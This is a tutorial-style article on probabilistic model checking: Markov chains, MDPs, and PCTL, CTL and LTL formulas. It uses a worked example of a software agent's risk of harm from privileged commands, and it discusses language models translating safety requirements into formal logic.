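# Probabilistic model checking of temporal logic properties for the safety of learned decision-making systems

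## Execution trees, Markov models and learned policies

Probabilistic model checking computes how likely a system is to meet a requirement. It works on a mathematical model of the system, in which probabilities represent whatever is uncertain, such as sensor noise, component failure or the next action of a program that makes random choices. The requirement is a formula in a temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "eventually" and "always". *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on the open-source model checker Storm, explains that such a tool can check whether the probability is above or below a threshold, or compute the probability itself to a guaranteed precision. For example, a safety engineer could check whether a software agent deletes production data with probability at most 5%, or compute that probability.

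Testers run the real system many times and record what happens, so their results cover only the executions that occurred in those runs. A model checker covers every execution that the model allows, including very long and very improbable ones. The trade magazine Dr. Dobb's described non-probabilistic model checking as "far from hit or miss" because it considers every possible state of a design. However, a failed test exposes a fault in the real system, whereas a model checker's result applies only to the model and doesn't account for behaviour that the modeller left out.

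### States and Markov chains

A state describes the system at one moment and must contain everything that affects what can happen next. The modeller first decides what to put in it. Volk and colleagues model Orchard, a children's board game in which the players try to pick all the fruit from four trees before a raven arrives. Their state records the fruit left on each tree, the position of the raven and the current throw of the die. They leave out the number of players, since the game is cooperative, and the contents of the basket, since only the fruit still on the trees matters for winning. A reduced game with two kinds of fruit, two pieces of each and a raven two steps away has 90 states, while the full game has around 22,500.

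A label, also called an "atomic proposition", is a fact that is true or false in a given state. The labels in the Orchard model include "PlayersWon" and "RavenWon". Requirements refer to labels rather than individual states, so the same question about winning applies to the 90-state game and the full one.

A Markov chain consists of a finite set of states, an initial state and, for each state, a probability for every possible next state. The probabilities out of a state add up to 1 and depend only on that state, not on what happened earlier. The chain makes one transition per time step.

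Take a software agent that works on a code repository, with five states and invented probabilities:

| State | What the agent is doing | Next state (probability) |
|---|---|---|
| planning | choosing its next step | editing (0.9), privileged (0.1) |
| editing | changing ordinary files | planning (0.5), done (0.5) |
| privileged | running a command with elevated permissions | planning (0.8), harm (0.2) |
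| done | nothing further; the task is complete | done (1) |
| harm | nothing further; it has caused damage, for instance by deleting production data | harm (1) |

The agent starts in planning. The states done and harm are final, and each has a single transition back to itself. These self-loops are a convention that makes every execution infinite, so the definitions need no special case for executions that stop. The Orchard model uses the same convention for a finished game.

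The chain makes the strong assumption that transition probabilities depend only on the current state. For example, the probability of moving from planning to privileged is 0.1 on every visit to planning. A real agent might well use privileged commands more often after several failed edits. The modeller can represent this by adding the number of failed edits to the state, but doing so makes the model larger.

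### Unfolding the chain into a tree

A path in a Markov chain is a sequence of states in which every step has a probability above zero. An infinite path is one complete execution. Unfolding the chain into an infinite tree shows all the executions together. The root is the starting state, and each node has one child for every state that can come next. Clarke, Emerson and Sistla described this construction for systems without probabilities in *Automatic Verification of Finite-State Concurrent Systems Using Temporal Logic Specifications* (1986). In the tree for a Markov chain, each branch also has a probability.

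The root of the software agent's tree is planning, which branches to editing with probability 0.9 and to privileged with probability 0.1. These two nodes lead to four nodes on the third level. Editing branches to planning and done, each with probability 0.5, and privileged branches to planning with probability 0.8 and to harm with probability 0.2.

Planning now appears three times in the tree, although the chain has only one planning state, because branches of a tree never rejoin. *Real-time and Probabilistic Temporal Logics* (Konur, 2010) includes this property in its definition of branching time, in which a point may have several futures but only one past. Each node therefore represents a whole history, such as "planning, then privileged, then planning again", and the state is only the last entry in that history. Since the next step depends only on the state, the subtrees below all planning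 nodes are identical. This repetition allows a chain of five states to represent an infinite tree, and a model checker to compute on the chain without building the tree.

The probability of a finite path is the product of the probabilities along it. Matsumoto, Watanabe and Waga (2026), in *Specification-Guided Path Shortcutting for Efficient Probabilistic Model Checking*, give the standard definition, which starts from the cylinder set of a finite path: the set of all infinite paths that begin with it. Writing P(s, t) for the probability of a step from s to t, the probability of the cylinder set of a path s₀, s₁, …, sₙ is

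P(s₀, s₁) × P(s₁, s₂) × … × P(sₙ₋₁, sₙ).

Exactly one probability measure on the infinite paths agrees with all these products, so the one-step numbers in the table settle the probability of every event that a temporal formula can describe. (Matsumoto and colleagues attach labels to transitions where most authors attach them to states, which changes the notation but not the multiplication.)

The path planning, privileged, harm has probability 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. The other three nodes on the third level have probabilities 0.45 (planning, editing, planning), 0.45 (planning, editing, done) and 0.08 (planning, privileged, planning), so the four sum to 1. A tester who ran this agent 50 times would have a 36% chance (0.98^50) of never seeing an execution that begins with the first path.

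Longer paths can also reach harm. The path planning → editing → planning → privileged → harm has probability 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.009, and the agent can repeat its loops any number of times before reaching harm. The reachability probability of harm is the total probability of all finite paths from the start that reach harm for the first time at their last state. Counting only first visits prevents double counting, because an execution that enters harm stays there and would otherwise be counted again at every later step. The sum has infinitely many terms, but a model checker can compute it by solving a system of linear equations.

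The definition begins with finite paths because a single infinite path often has probability zero. For the execution that alternates between planning and editing forever, the first round trip has probability 0.45, the first two together about 0.2, and the first ten about 0.0003, and the product shrinks towards zero as the path continues. That path is still in the tree, so not every path ends in done or harm, even though the probability of ending in one of them is 1. More generally, Matsumoto and colleagues state the standard result that an execution of a finite Markov chain ends up, with probability 1, in a bottom strongly connected component, which is a group of states that can all reach one another but cannot reach any state outside the group. The example has two such groups, done by itself and harm by itself.

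### Choices, policies and induced chains

A Markov decision process (MDP) can represent choices that have no natural probability. For example, when the Orchard die shows a basket, the player may pick any fruit, and the rules don't specify how likely each pick is. Each state of an MDP has one or more available actions, and each action has its own probabilities for the next state. Volk and colleagues treat a Markov chain as the special case of an MDP with exactly one action in each state.

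The software agent becomes an MDP once its planning state offers two actions. The action "fast" leads to editing with probability 0.9 and to privileged with probability 0.1, as before. "Careful" leads to editing with probability 0.99 and to privileged with probability 0.01. The other four states keep their single set of probabilities.

In this MDP, the path (planning, privileged, harm) has no probability yet. *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2024) explains that a Markov chain with a starting state determines a unique probability measure over paths, but an MDP does so only after a policy has fixed the choices. A policy, also called a strategy or scheduler, is a rule that picks an available action in each state and may take into account the whole path that led there. The resulting Markov chain is called the induced chain. If the agent always chooses fast,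 the induced chain is the original example and the path has probability 0.02. If it always chooses careful, the probability is 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002, and a set of 50 test runs would miss the path entirely about 90% of the time.

Both of those policies are memoryless, meaning that the action depends only on the current state, and each induced chain has the same five states as the MDP. Policies with memory need more states. If the agent chooses fast on its first visit to planning and careful on every later one, planning alone no longer determines what happens next. The induced chain then needs two versions of that state, one for the first visit and one for later visits, which makes six states in all. If the agent instead chooses fast only on visits 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, counting the visits takes a counter with no upper limit, so the induced chain is infinite.

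*Synthesis of Safety Specifications for Probabilistic Systems* (2025) covers every case by defining the states of the induced chain as the finite histories of the MDP. Each history is a possible node of an execution tree, so in its most general form the induced chain is the tree itself, with one state per node. Checking is practical because many policies permit a much smaller equivalent chain. *Learning Probabilistic Temporal Logic Specifications for Stochastic Systems* (2025) considers only policies whose choices depend on the current state and a finite set of memory values, because these induce finite chains and are sufficient for requirements in linear temporal logic (LTL), whose formulas describe single executions.

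A policy may also choose actions at random. An agent that chooses fast or careful with equal probability each time it plans moves to privileged with probability 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.055. Its induced chain again has five states, and the planning row of its transition matrix contains 0.945 and 0.055.

An MDP thus supports safety questions about a particular policy, which can be answered from the induced chain, and about all policies at once. Volk and colleagues describe the second as the standard kind of query, which asks whether the probability stays below the threshold for every policy or whether at least one policy meets it. If the probability of harm stays below 5% under every policy, the engineer need not examine the agent's choices. Such a result is rare for a system with powerful actions, since the set of all policies includes the worst one. Without it, the engineer must find out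 what the actual policy does.

### Learned policies

A learned policy is a neural network, possibly a language model, trained to map observations to actions. For a controller, the observation might be a list of sensor readings and the action a steering angle. For the software agent, the observation is text (the task, the files opened so far, the output of earlier commands) and the action is the next command.

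An engineer can often read a hand-written policy's choices directly from its code. For example, a line might tell the agent to use careful whenever the repository belongs to a live service. A neural network's code has no such line. It contains general instructions to multiply the input by a table of numbers, apply a simple function to each result, and pass the output to the next layer. Two networks can have identical code while one always picks fast and the other always picks careful, because the numbers in their tables, called weights, differ. A small controller may have thousands of weights and a large language model hundreds of billions, and usually no single weight corresponds to a rule that a person could state. An engineer who has the full program therefore still has to run it to find out what the policy is.

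Running a policy network on one input is straightforward. An engineer can present an observation, record the action or the probabilities of the possible actions, and enter them in the model without understanding the network's weights. If the MDP has a few thousand states and the network is memoryless, repeating this for every state yields the induced Markov chain.

Language-model agents fit this scheme less neatly. Most sample their output, so the policy is random and one query shows only one draw from it. They also receive a transcript of their earlier steps, so the policy depends on history. A limit on the transcript's length keeps the number of possible histories finite, but still far too large to list. The agent also acts on what it observes, which may be less than the full state. If the transcript does not show that a credential has elevated permissions, the agent cannot treat that situation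 differently from a harmless one, even if the difference matters in the model. Volk and colleagues mention an extension for this case, the partially observable MDP, in which a policy has access only to restricted observations.

The state *planning* in the example has the same problem. It covers many different prompts, and an agent might choose *fast* on nearly all of them and *careful* on a few. The probability of 0.1 for the step to *privileged* is then an average over the prompts the agent happens to receive, and it holds as long as the mixture of prompts stays the same.

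### Origins of the method

Temporal logic was applied to ordinary programs before learned policies. Pnueli (1977), in *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, observed that the usual notion of correctness, stopping with the right output, did not suit operating systems, for which stopping is abnormal. He modelled a program as a set of states with a transition relation and focused on two kinds of property: invariance, meaning that something holds throughout an execution, and eventuality, meaning that one situation always leads to another later. Engineers still had to construct the proofs by hand. Clarke and Emerson (1982), in *Design and synthesis of synchronization skeletons using branching time temporal logic*, a paper from a 1981 workshop, introduced the idea of checking a finite model by algorithm. They also introduced computation tree logic (CTL), whose formulas state what holds on all paths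 or on some path of the tree of possible executions. Queille and Sifakis developed model checking independently in France. By 1986, Clarke and colleagues had reported a procedure whose running time grew in proportion to the size of the formula and of the state graph, and which handled several hundred states in seconds. Hansson and Jonsson then added probability in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), published in journal form in 1994. As Konur explains, PCTL replaces CTL's "all paths" and "some path" with probabilities. A typical PCTL requirement was that, after a request, a service follows within two seconds with probability at least 98%.

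## Writing a safety requirement as a formula

A model checker needs the requirement as a formula that is either true or false in each state. An engineer builds a PCTL formula from labels, logical connectives, temporal operators and probability bounds. To write it, the engineer must decide details that an English sentence can leave open, such as when a time limit starts and whether "at most 5%" applies to a whole run or to each risky step.

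### The grammar of PCTL

PCTL has state formulas, which are true or false in a state, and path formulas, which are true or false of one infinite path. Lecture slides from the developers of PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, give this grammar, in which vertical bars separate the alternatives:

```
state formula   φ ::= true | a | φ ∧ φ | ¬φ | P~p [ψ]
path formula    ψ ::= X φ | φ U≤k φ | φ U φ
```

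Here *a* is a label, ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". The sign ~ stands for <, ≤, ≥ or >, p is a probability, and k is a number of steps. "Or" and "if … then" (written →) can be built from ∧ and ¬. The path operators have these meanings:

- **Next.** X φ is true of a path if φ is true in its second state, one step after the start.
- **Bounded until.** φ₁ U≤k φ₂ is true if φ₂ becomes true within k steps and φ₁ is true in every state before that.
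- **Until.** φ₁ U φ₂ is the same without a time limit, but φ₂ must still become true at some point.

The state formula P~p [ψ] is true in a state if the total probability of the paths from that state that satisfy ψ meets the bound. For the software agent, P≥0.9 [X editing] is true in planning, because the next state is editing with probability 0.9. P≥0.5 [editing U done] is true in editing. Definitions of "until" vary slightly. *Synthesis of Safety Specifications for Probabilistic Systems* requires φ₁ to be true in the final state as well. Under that definition, no path could satisfy "editing U done", because no state is both editing and done.

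Two more operators are abbreviations. F φ ("eventually φ") means true U φ, and F≤k φ means that φ is true in some state within the first k steps. G φ ("always φ") means that φ is true in every state of the path. A path violates G φ exactly when it reaches a state where φ is false, so P≥0.95 [G ¬harm] is equivalent to P≤0.05 [F harm].

A complete PCTL formula is a state formula, and checking a system normally means evaluating the formula in the initial state. If a model has several initial states, PRISM returns true only if the bound holds from all of them. An engineer can also write P=? [F harm] to get the probability itself.

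### Four safety requirements

The table shows four requirements as formulas, with the result of each for the agent that always chooses *fast*. In the last row, using a privileged command counts as the fault, and returning to planning counts as the recovery.

| Requirement | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The agent never causes harm | P≤0 [F harm] | false |
| It causes harm with probability at most 5% | P≤0.05 [F harm] | true; the probability is about 4.3% |
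| It causes harm with probability at most 1% within 100 steps | P≤0.01 [F≤100 harm] | false; the two-step path to harm already has probability 2% |
| After any fault, it recovers within K steps with probability at least p | P≥1 [G (fault → P≥p [F≤K recovered])] | true for p up to 0.8 |

An agent that always chooses *careful* reaches harm with probability about 0.4%, so it meets the second and third requirements. It fails the first because any path to harm, however improbable, violates that requirement. The recovery requirement gives the same result for both agents, because a privileged command leads back to planning with probability 0.8 whichever action came before. A longer time limit doesn't help, since the agent can't leave harm.

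The recovery formula has one probability operator inside another. The inner part, P≥p [F≤K recovered], is true in states from which recovery is likely enough, and the outer part requires this in every reachable fault state. It is easy to forget the outer part and check only the initial state. For example, the PRISM slides include the formula send → P≥0.95 [true U≤10 deliver], which means that if a message is sent, it arrives within 10 steps with probability at least 95%. If no message is being sent in the initial state, the formula is true there even for a network that never delivers anything.

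### Why branching matters

Two systems can produce the same sequences of labels with the same probabilities and still differ in a way that matters for safety. In these two trees, each arrow shows the probability of a step, and harm and done then repeat forever:

```
Late:    working --1--> working --0.05--> harm
                                --0.95--> done

Early:   working --0.05--> working --1--> harm
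                 --0.95--> working --1--> done
```

Both trees produce the sequence "working, working, harm" with probability 0.05 and "working, working, done" with probability 0.95. Both therefore satisfy P≤0.05 [F harm], and any other condition on single sequences of labels also has the same probability in both trees. But the outcome is decided at the last step in the late tree and at the first step in the early tree, where one of the two middle states is certain to lead to harm. An agent in that state might have started a deletion job that it can't cancel, even though the state is still labeled "working".

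A nested formula separates the trees:

P>0 [F (working ∧ P≥1 [F harm])]

The formula is true if the system can reach a working state from which harm is certain. It can in the early tree but not in the late one, where harm has probability 0.05 from both working states. An engineer can rule out reaching such a state by requiring P≤0 instead of P>0.

*Synthesis of Safety Specifications for Probabilistic Systems* proves that some nested formulas have no equivalent without nesting. Like the example of the two trees, the proof relies on the fact that, without nesting, whether a path satisfies a path formula depends only on its sequence of labels. The paper also gives an MDP in which nesting changes which policy is best. One policy avoids a bad label with probability 3/4, the highest possible, but has only a 1/2 probability of always staying in states from which the chance of avoiding the label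 is at least 7/12. For another policy, this nested probability is 2/3. If the nested probability must be at least 7/12, the first policy fails and the second passes.

The engineer supplies an MDP and a formula, and the paper's algorithm searches for a policy that satisfies the formula. Despite its title, the paper doesn't derive safety requirements from data or from a description of a system. The algorithm works for Continuing PCTL, a restricted part of PCTL that allows nesting but excludes "or" and "next". Its "weak until" operator, unlike "until", also accepts paths on which the first condition stays true forever and the second never becomes true.

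For each state, the algorithm keeps a list of combinations of guarantees that a single policy can provide from there. Each combination records which parts of the formula are true and a lower bound on the probability of each path formula it contains. The algorithm starts from guarantees that some policy can provide with probability 1, then repeatedly works backwards from next states to earlier ones until the initial state has a combination that meets every threshold. Each combination comes with a policy that achieves it, which may need memory and random choices. If some policy can satisfy the formula even with slightly stricter thresholds, the algorithm will find a suitable policy. In the paper's test case, the aim is to maximise the probability that a simulated robot on slippery ground always stays in positions from which it has at least a 60% chance of avoiding the unsafe edges.

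### "On all paths" and "with probability 1"

CTL's "on all paths" can be stricter than PCTL's "with probability 1". If someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, heads comes up eventually with probability 1, but the tree still contains the path on which every toss is tails. The CTL formula "on all paths, eventually heads" is therefore false, while P≥1 [F heads] is true. The CTL formula "on all paths, eventually done or harm" is also false, because the software agent has a path that moves between planning and editing forever.

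The two logics agree about "always" on finite Markov chains. If any path violates G safe, it reaches an unsafe state after finitely many steps. The finite path up to that state has positive probability, so the probability of G safe is below 1. An engineer can therefore check "harm is impossible" without knowing the exact transition probabilities, as long as the model is correct about which transitions are possible. CTL is often too strict for requirements that something good eventually happens, such as the agent finishing its task, because it counts infinite paths of probability zero as failures.

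### LTL, PCTL* and time limits on responses

In PCTL, each temporal operator needs its own probability operator. This rules out P≥0.95 [G (fault → F≤K recovered)], because F≤K recovered is a path formula directly inside another path formula. LTL allows this nesting, and an engineer can put one probability bound around a whole LTL formula. LTL can also express "infinitely often" as G F, for example to require a controller to keep returning to a safe position.

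PCTL* formulas can combine temporal operators freely and nest probability bounds. Zimmermann (2024) credits the logic to Aziz, Singhal and Balarin. *On Probabilistic ω-Pushdown Systems, and ω-Probabilistic Computational Tree Logic* (2022) notes that every PCTL formula is also a PCTL* formula. The extra freedom of LTL and PCTL* generally makes checking more computationally demanding.

| Logic | Probability bounds | Temporal operators combine freely | Can separate the two trees |
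|---|---|---|---|
| CTL | none | no | yes |
| LTL with a bound | one, around the whole formula | yes | no |
| PCTL | any number, can be nested | no | yes |
| PCTL* | any number, can be nested | yes | yes |

The PCTL version of the recovery requirement sets a minimum probability of recovery from each fault, while the LTL version sets a minimum probability that a whole run contains no failed recovery. A system that recovers with probability 0.99 from each of 100 independent faults in a run satisfies the PCTL version with p = 0.99, but it recovers from all 100 faults in only about 37% of runs.

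An engineer can check the whole-run version without an LTL checker by adding a counter to the model. The counter is idle until a fault occurs, then counts the steps since that fault until recovery resets it to idle. If it reaches K without a recovery, the model moves to a final state labelled "late". New faults don't restart the count, since one recovery meets the requirement for all open faults and the oldest has the earliest deadline. The requirement P≥0.95 [G (fault → F≤K recovered)] then becomes P≤0.05 [F late], an ordinary reachability property.

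For example, suppose the software agent must finish its task within three steps of starting to edit. The counter can be idle, 0, 1 or 2, and a run that misses the deadline moves to late. The extended model has nine reachable states instead of five, and it reaches late with probability about 27%, so the agent keeps the rule in about 73% of runs. In general, the counter multiplies the number of states by at most K + 2. Some logics put the clock in the formula instead. In Konur's example from Real-Time Temporal Logic, a traffic light that is red at time T must turn green between times T + 3 and T + 5. A counter in the model can similarly encode traffic laws with time limits.

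### Choosing the threshold and the time limit

The threshold should reflect how often the system will run. At a 4.3% chance of harm per run, 1,000 runs of the software agent would cause harm about 43 times on average. If the operator accepts at most a 1% chance of any harm across 10,000 runs, a threshold of one in a million per run is enough, even if the runs are not independent.

A true-or-false answer also doesn't show how close the probability is to the threshold, whereas asking for P=? gives the probability itself. The software agent meets the 5% limit at 4.3%, but if privileged commands caused harm with probability 0.24 instead of 0.2, the total would be about 5.1% and the agent would fail the requirement.

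Whether a requirement needs a time limit depends on whether runs end. The software agent finishes with probability 1, so its risk per run needs no time limit. A controller that runs forever with the same small risk at every step will eventually cause harm with probability 1, so it must fail a requirement that has a 5% threshold and no time limit. Its requirement needs a time limit that matches a real period of use. A controller that makes ten decisions per second makes 864,000 per day. If each has a one-in-a-million chance of causing harm, the risk over a day is about 58%.

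### Mistakes that can pass unnoticed

A wrong formula can produce a correct calculation and a reassuring answer. Some common mistakes make a requirement easier to meet:

- **Wrong labels.** A harmful state without the "harm" label doesn't count. Suppose that a model counts deleted files up to a maximum of 100 and the engineer defines harm as "more than 100 files deleted". No state has the label, and the probability of harm is zero. Before relying on a result, the engineer can list the states with each label and check that the system can reach them.
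- **A trigger that never occurs.** If the model contains no faults, every requirement of the form "after a fault, …" is true. The engineer can check this with P=? [F fault]. A rare trigger also lowers the overall risk. The software agent ever uses a privileged command in only about 18% of runs, and about 23% of those runs end in harm. PRISM's *The P operator* shows how to compute such a conditional probability by dividing one probability by another.
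- **A time limit that is too short.** The software agent needs at least two steps to reach harm, so P≤0 [F≤1 harm] is true. The probability is 2% within two steps and about 3.1% within four, and it approaches 4.3% as the limit grows. Computing it for several limits shows whether the chosen one cuts off most of the risk.

No tool can determine for every requirement written in PCTL whether it is contradictory or trivially true. *The General and Finite Satisfiability Problems for PCTL are Undecidable* (2024) shows that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary PCTL formula is satisfied by some Markov chain, even when only finite chains are considered. *The Satisfiability and Validity Problems for Probabilistic Computational Tree Logic* (2025) extends the undecidability result to validity, the question of whether a formula is true in every Markov chain. Engineers can still find many mistakes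 by checking the formula on small models with known answers, such as the two trees.

### Translating requirements with language models

A language model can translate an English requirement into a formal language, but the translation may have the wrong meaning even when its syntax is correct. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) report in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey of 38 studies, that only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations on one benchmark had the correct meaning. They warn that a model checker given a wrong formula may fail to detect that a plan is unsafe.

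These figures come from *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) and are for the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL) rather than PCTL. The models had to translate a description of an initial situation and a goal into a problem file for planning software. GPT-4o, without extra training on the task, got 24.8% right. The higher figure is for a version of Gemma 2 27B that the researchers had trained on the task. Of GPT-4o's translations, 96.1% had valid syntax and 94.4% described a problem that a planner could solve, so most of the wrong ones would have passed both tests. To judge meaning, Zuo and colleagues converted each translation and its reference answer into graphs and checked whether they represented the same planning problem.

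The results don't directly predict how well current models translate safety requirements. The benchmark covers only stacking blocks, carrying balls between rooms and painting floor tiles. Many errors came from models adding object types that the supplied problem definition didn't use, and accuracy rose considerably when the researchers ignored this mistake. Some problems are also very large. *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025) describes the original task, with up to 100 objects, as extremely challenging and uses only problems with fewer than 10 objects.

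*Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood, 2026) tested six newer models on goals that video game testers had written informally. It found significant progress but also occasional failures, and attributed the failures to ambiguous wording and to limits in how the planning model represented the game. For temporal logic, Dantas and colleagues report that leading models produce syntactically valid LTL more than 90% of the time, but that the formulas often don't express the intended meaning. Some tools ask the user about ambiguous wording or split a complex requirement into simpler parts. According to the survey, both methods reduce errors but don't guarantee a correct translation.

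## Computing whether the formula holds

A model checker evaluates a PCTL formula by finding the states in which its smallest subformulas are true, then using those sets to evaluate the larger ones. The final set contains the states in which the whole formula is true, and the system meets the requirement if its initial state is in that set. According to *On the connections between PCTL and Dynamic Programming* (2009), this procedure decides formulas of any complexity exactly and in finite time on finite Markov chains.

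The formula below requires that, with probability at least 0.95, the software agent never enters a state from which harm is at least 20% likely:

P≥0.95 [G ¬P≥0.2 [F harm]]

The innermost subformula, harm, is a label, so the checker can read the states that satisfy it directly from the model. It then finds the states that satisfy P≥0.2 [F harm] and treats that set as another label. All other states satisfy the negation. The checker evaluates the outer operator last. "Not" and "and" need only set operations, so only the probability operators require numerical computation, and the method depends on the path formula.

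### Next and bounded until

For P~p [X φ], the checker adds the probabilities of the transitions from a state to states that satisfy φ, and compares the sum with p. For example, P≥0.2 [X harm] is true in privileged, where the sum is exactly 0.2, and in harm, whose self-loop has probability 1. The checker can compute the sums for all states at once by multiplying the transition matrix by a column vector with a 1 for each state that satisfies φ and a 0 for every other state.

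Bounded until repeats the multiplication. Let xₖ(s) be the probability that a path from s satisfies φ₁ U≤k φ₂. If φ₂ is true in s, the value is 1. If neither φ₁ nor φ₂ is true in s, the path has already failed and the value is 0. In the remaining states the value is 0 for k = 0, and for larger k the path must take one step and then succeed within k − 1 steps:

xₖ(s) = sum over all states t of P(s, t) × xₖ₋₁(t)

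For F≤4 harm, the value of harm is always 1 and the value of done is always 0. The other three develop as follows for the agent that always chooses fast:

| Steps allowed | planning | editing | privileged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.216 |
| 4 | 0.0306 | 0.01 | 0.216 |

The last value for planning is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.216 = 0.0306. This equals the total probability of the three paths that reach harm within four steps: 0.02 for the direct one, 0.009 for the one that edits first, and 0.0016 for the one that uses a privileged command twice. Computing the table doesn't require listing the paths, whose number can grow exponentially with the time limit. The table also gives the answer for every state, which the checker needs whenever the operator is nested inside a larger formula.

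### Until without a time limit

When the until formula has no time limit, the checker starts with two searches of the graph of states and transitions. One finds the states with probability 0. It starts from the states that satisfy φ₂ and works backwards, adding every φ₁ state that has a transition into the set found so far. The remaining states cannot satisfy the formula, so they have probability 0. For F harm, the search starts at harm and adds privileged, then planning, then editing, which leaves only done with probability 0.

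To find the states with probability 1, the checker searches backwards from the probability-0 states, passing only through states where φ₂ is false. Every state it reaches can still fail to satisfy the formula, so its probability is below 1. From done, this search reaches editing, planning and privileged, which leaves harm as the only state with probability 1. Both searches depend only on which transitions are possible. *Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems*, a tutorial on checking MDPs by Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, notes that finding these states in advance can reduce rounding errors and speed up the numerical computation.

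The remaining states each get an equation. Writing x(s) for the probability of ever reaching harm from s, the agent that always chooses fast has

```
x(planning)   = 0.9 x(editing) + 0.1 x(privileged)
x(editing)    = 0.5 x(planning)
x(privileged) = 0.8 x(planning) + 0.2
```

Substituting the last two equations into the first gives x(planning) = 0.53 x(planning) + 0.02, so x(planning) = 0.02/0.47 ≈ 0.0426. Two steps after planning, the agent is back in planning with probability 0.53, in done with probability 0.45 and in harm with probability 0.02. It repeats these two-step rounds until it reaches done or harm, so the probability that it ends in harm is 0.02/(0.45 + 0.02) = 0.02/0.47.

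| State | Probability of ever reaching harm | As a fraction |
|---|---|---|
| planning | 0.0426 | 2/47 |
| editing | 0.0213 | 1/47 |
| privileged | 0.2340 | 11/47 |
| done | 0 | 0 |
| harm | 1 | 1 |

The requirement P≤0.05 [F harm] is therefore true in planning, where the agent starts, and also in editing and done. It is false in privileged and harm.

The search for probability-0 states saves time and also ensures that the equations have a unique solution. Without it, the equation for done would be x(done) = x(done), which is true for any number. Setting x(done) to 1 would make every other value 1 as well, so the equations would have a solution in which the agent is certain to cause harm. The checker rules this out by fixing x(done) at 0.

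### The nested requirement

From these values, P≥0.2 [F harm] is true in privileged and harm. The outer operator requires the agent to avoid both states with probability at least 0.95, so the checker computes the probability of ever entering one of them and compares it with 0.05. Every path from planning to harm passes through privileged, which simplifies the equations:

y(planning) = 0.9 y(editing) + 0.1 and y(editing) = 0.5 y(planning)

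The solution is y(planning) = 0.1/0.55 ≈ 0.1818. The agent avoids the dangerous states with probability about 0.82, so it fails this requirement even though it meets "harm at most 5%".

| Subformula | States in which it is true |
|---|---|
| harm | harm |
| P≥0.2 [F harm] | privileged, harm |
| ¬P≥0.2 [F harm] | planning, editing, done |
| P≥0.95 [G ¬P≥0.2 [F harm]] | done |

We can check this result with an until formula that has a condition on its left side. The probability of finishing without using a privileged command, P=? [¬privileged U done], comes from solving z(planning) = 0.9 z(editing) and z(editing) = 0.5 z(planning) + 0.5. This gives z(planning) = 0.45/0.55 ≈ 0.8182. Adding the 0.1818 probability of using a privileged command gives 1, as expected, because with probability 1 a run either finishes without using a privileged command or uses one.

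### Minimum and maximum probabilities in an MDP

In an MDP, a bound such as P≤0.05 [F harm] must hold under every policy, so the checker computes the maximum probability and compares it with 0.05. For a lower bound such as P≥0.95 [F done], it computes the minimum probability and compares it with 0.95.

There are infinitely many policies, but Forejt and colleagues rely on the fact that there is always a policy without memory or random choices that achieves the minimum probability of reaching a set of states, and another that achieves the maximum. The MDP with fast and careful has only two such policies. Always choosing fast gives a harm probability of 0.0426. Always choosing careful gives x(planning) = 0.503 x(planning) + 0.002, so the probability is 0.002/0.497 ≈ 0.0040. Choosing at random with equal probability gives a value in between, about 0.0228. The MDP thus satisfies "harm at most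 5%" under all policies, but "harm at most 1%" under only some.

A time limit changes this, because the best action can then depend on how many steps remain. In an example from Forejt and colleagues, a system can attempt a task in two ways. The risky procedure succeeds with probability 0.5 and otherwise fails permanently. The safe procedure succeeds with probability 0.3, fails with probability 0.1 and lets the system start again with probability 0.6. With unlimited time, always choosing the safe procedure is best and succeeds with probability 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. With one step left, the risky procedure is better.

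With two policies, the checker could simply solve the equations for each. But 20 states with two actions each already allow more than a million memoryless policies, so checkers use other methods. All of them start from equations that replace the fixed action with the best or worst one. For the maximum probability of harm, the equation for planning becomes

x(planning) = max(0.9 x(editing) + 0.1 x(privileged), 0.99 x(editing) + 0.01 x(privileged))

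The equations for editing and privileged stay the same, and for the minimum, "min" replaces "max".

**Policy iteration** starts with any memoryless policy, solves its linear equations, and then switches each state to the action that looks best given those values. To minimise harm starting from fast, the checker first obtains 0.0213 for editing and 0.2340 for privileged. Using careful once would then give 0.99 × 0.0213 + 0.01 × 0.2340 ≈ 0.0234, which is lower than the 0.0426 for fast, so the checker switches planning to careful. The new equations give 0.0040 for planning. Fast would now give about 0.0221, so the computation ends. It always ends because there are finitely many memoryless policies and the checker only switches for a strict improvement.

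**Linear programming** turns "max" into one inequality per action. For the maximum probability of harm, the program is:

```
minimise    x(planning) + x(editing) + x(privileged)
subject to  x(planning)   ≥ 0.9 x(editing) + 0.1 x(privileged)
            x(planning)   ≥ 0.99 x(editing) + 0.01 x(privileged)
            x(editing)    ≥ 0.5 x(planning)
            x(privileged) ≥ 0.8 x(planning) + 0.2
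```

The inequalities keep every value at or above the true maximum probability, and minimising the sum lowers the values to that maximum. Computing the minimum probability means reversing the inequalities and maximising the sum. This method can give exact answers, but Forejt and colleagues found that it doesn't scale to the models that engineers usually check.

**Value iteration** continues the computation for bounded until, choosing the best action at every step, until the values almost stop changing. For the maximum, the values of planning start at 0, 0.02, 0.02, 0.0306, as in the table above, and approach 0.0426. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (2021) describes value iteration as the most common choice in probabilistic model checkers because of its speed and scalability.

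The graph searches must also be adjusted to distinguish "some policy can reach harm" from "every policy might reach harm". Suppose planning had a third action, "wait", which leads back to planning with probability 1. A policy that always waits never causes harm, so the minimum probability from planning would be 0. The backward search for minimum probabilities therefore adds a state only if all its actions can lead into the set found so far, while the search for maximum probabilities requires only one such action.

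### Nested operators in an MDP

In an MDP, each probability operator covers all policies separately from the operators around it, so a nested formula can combine an inner answer that depends on one policy with an outer answer that depends on another.

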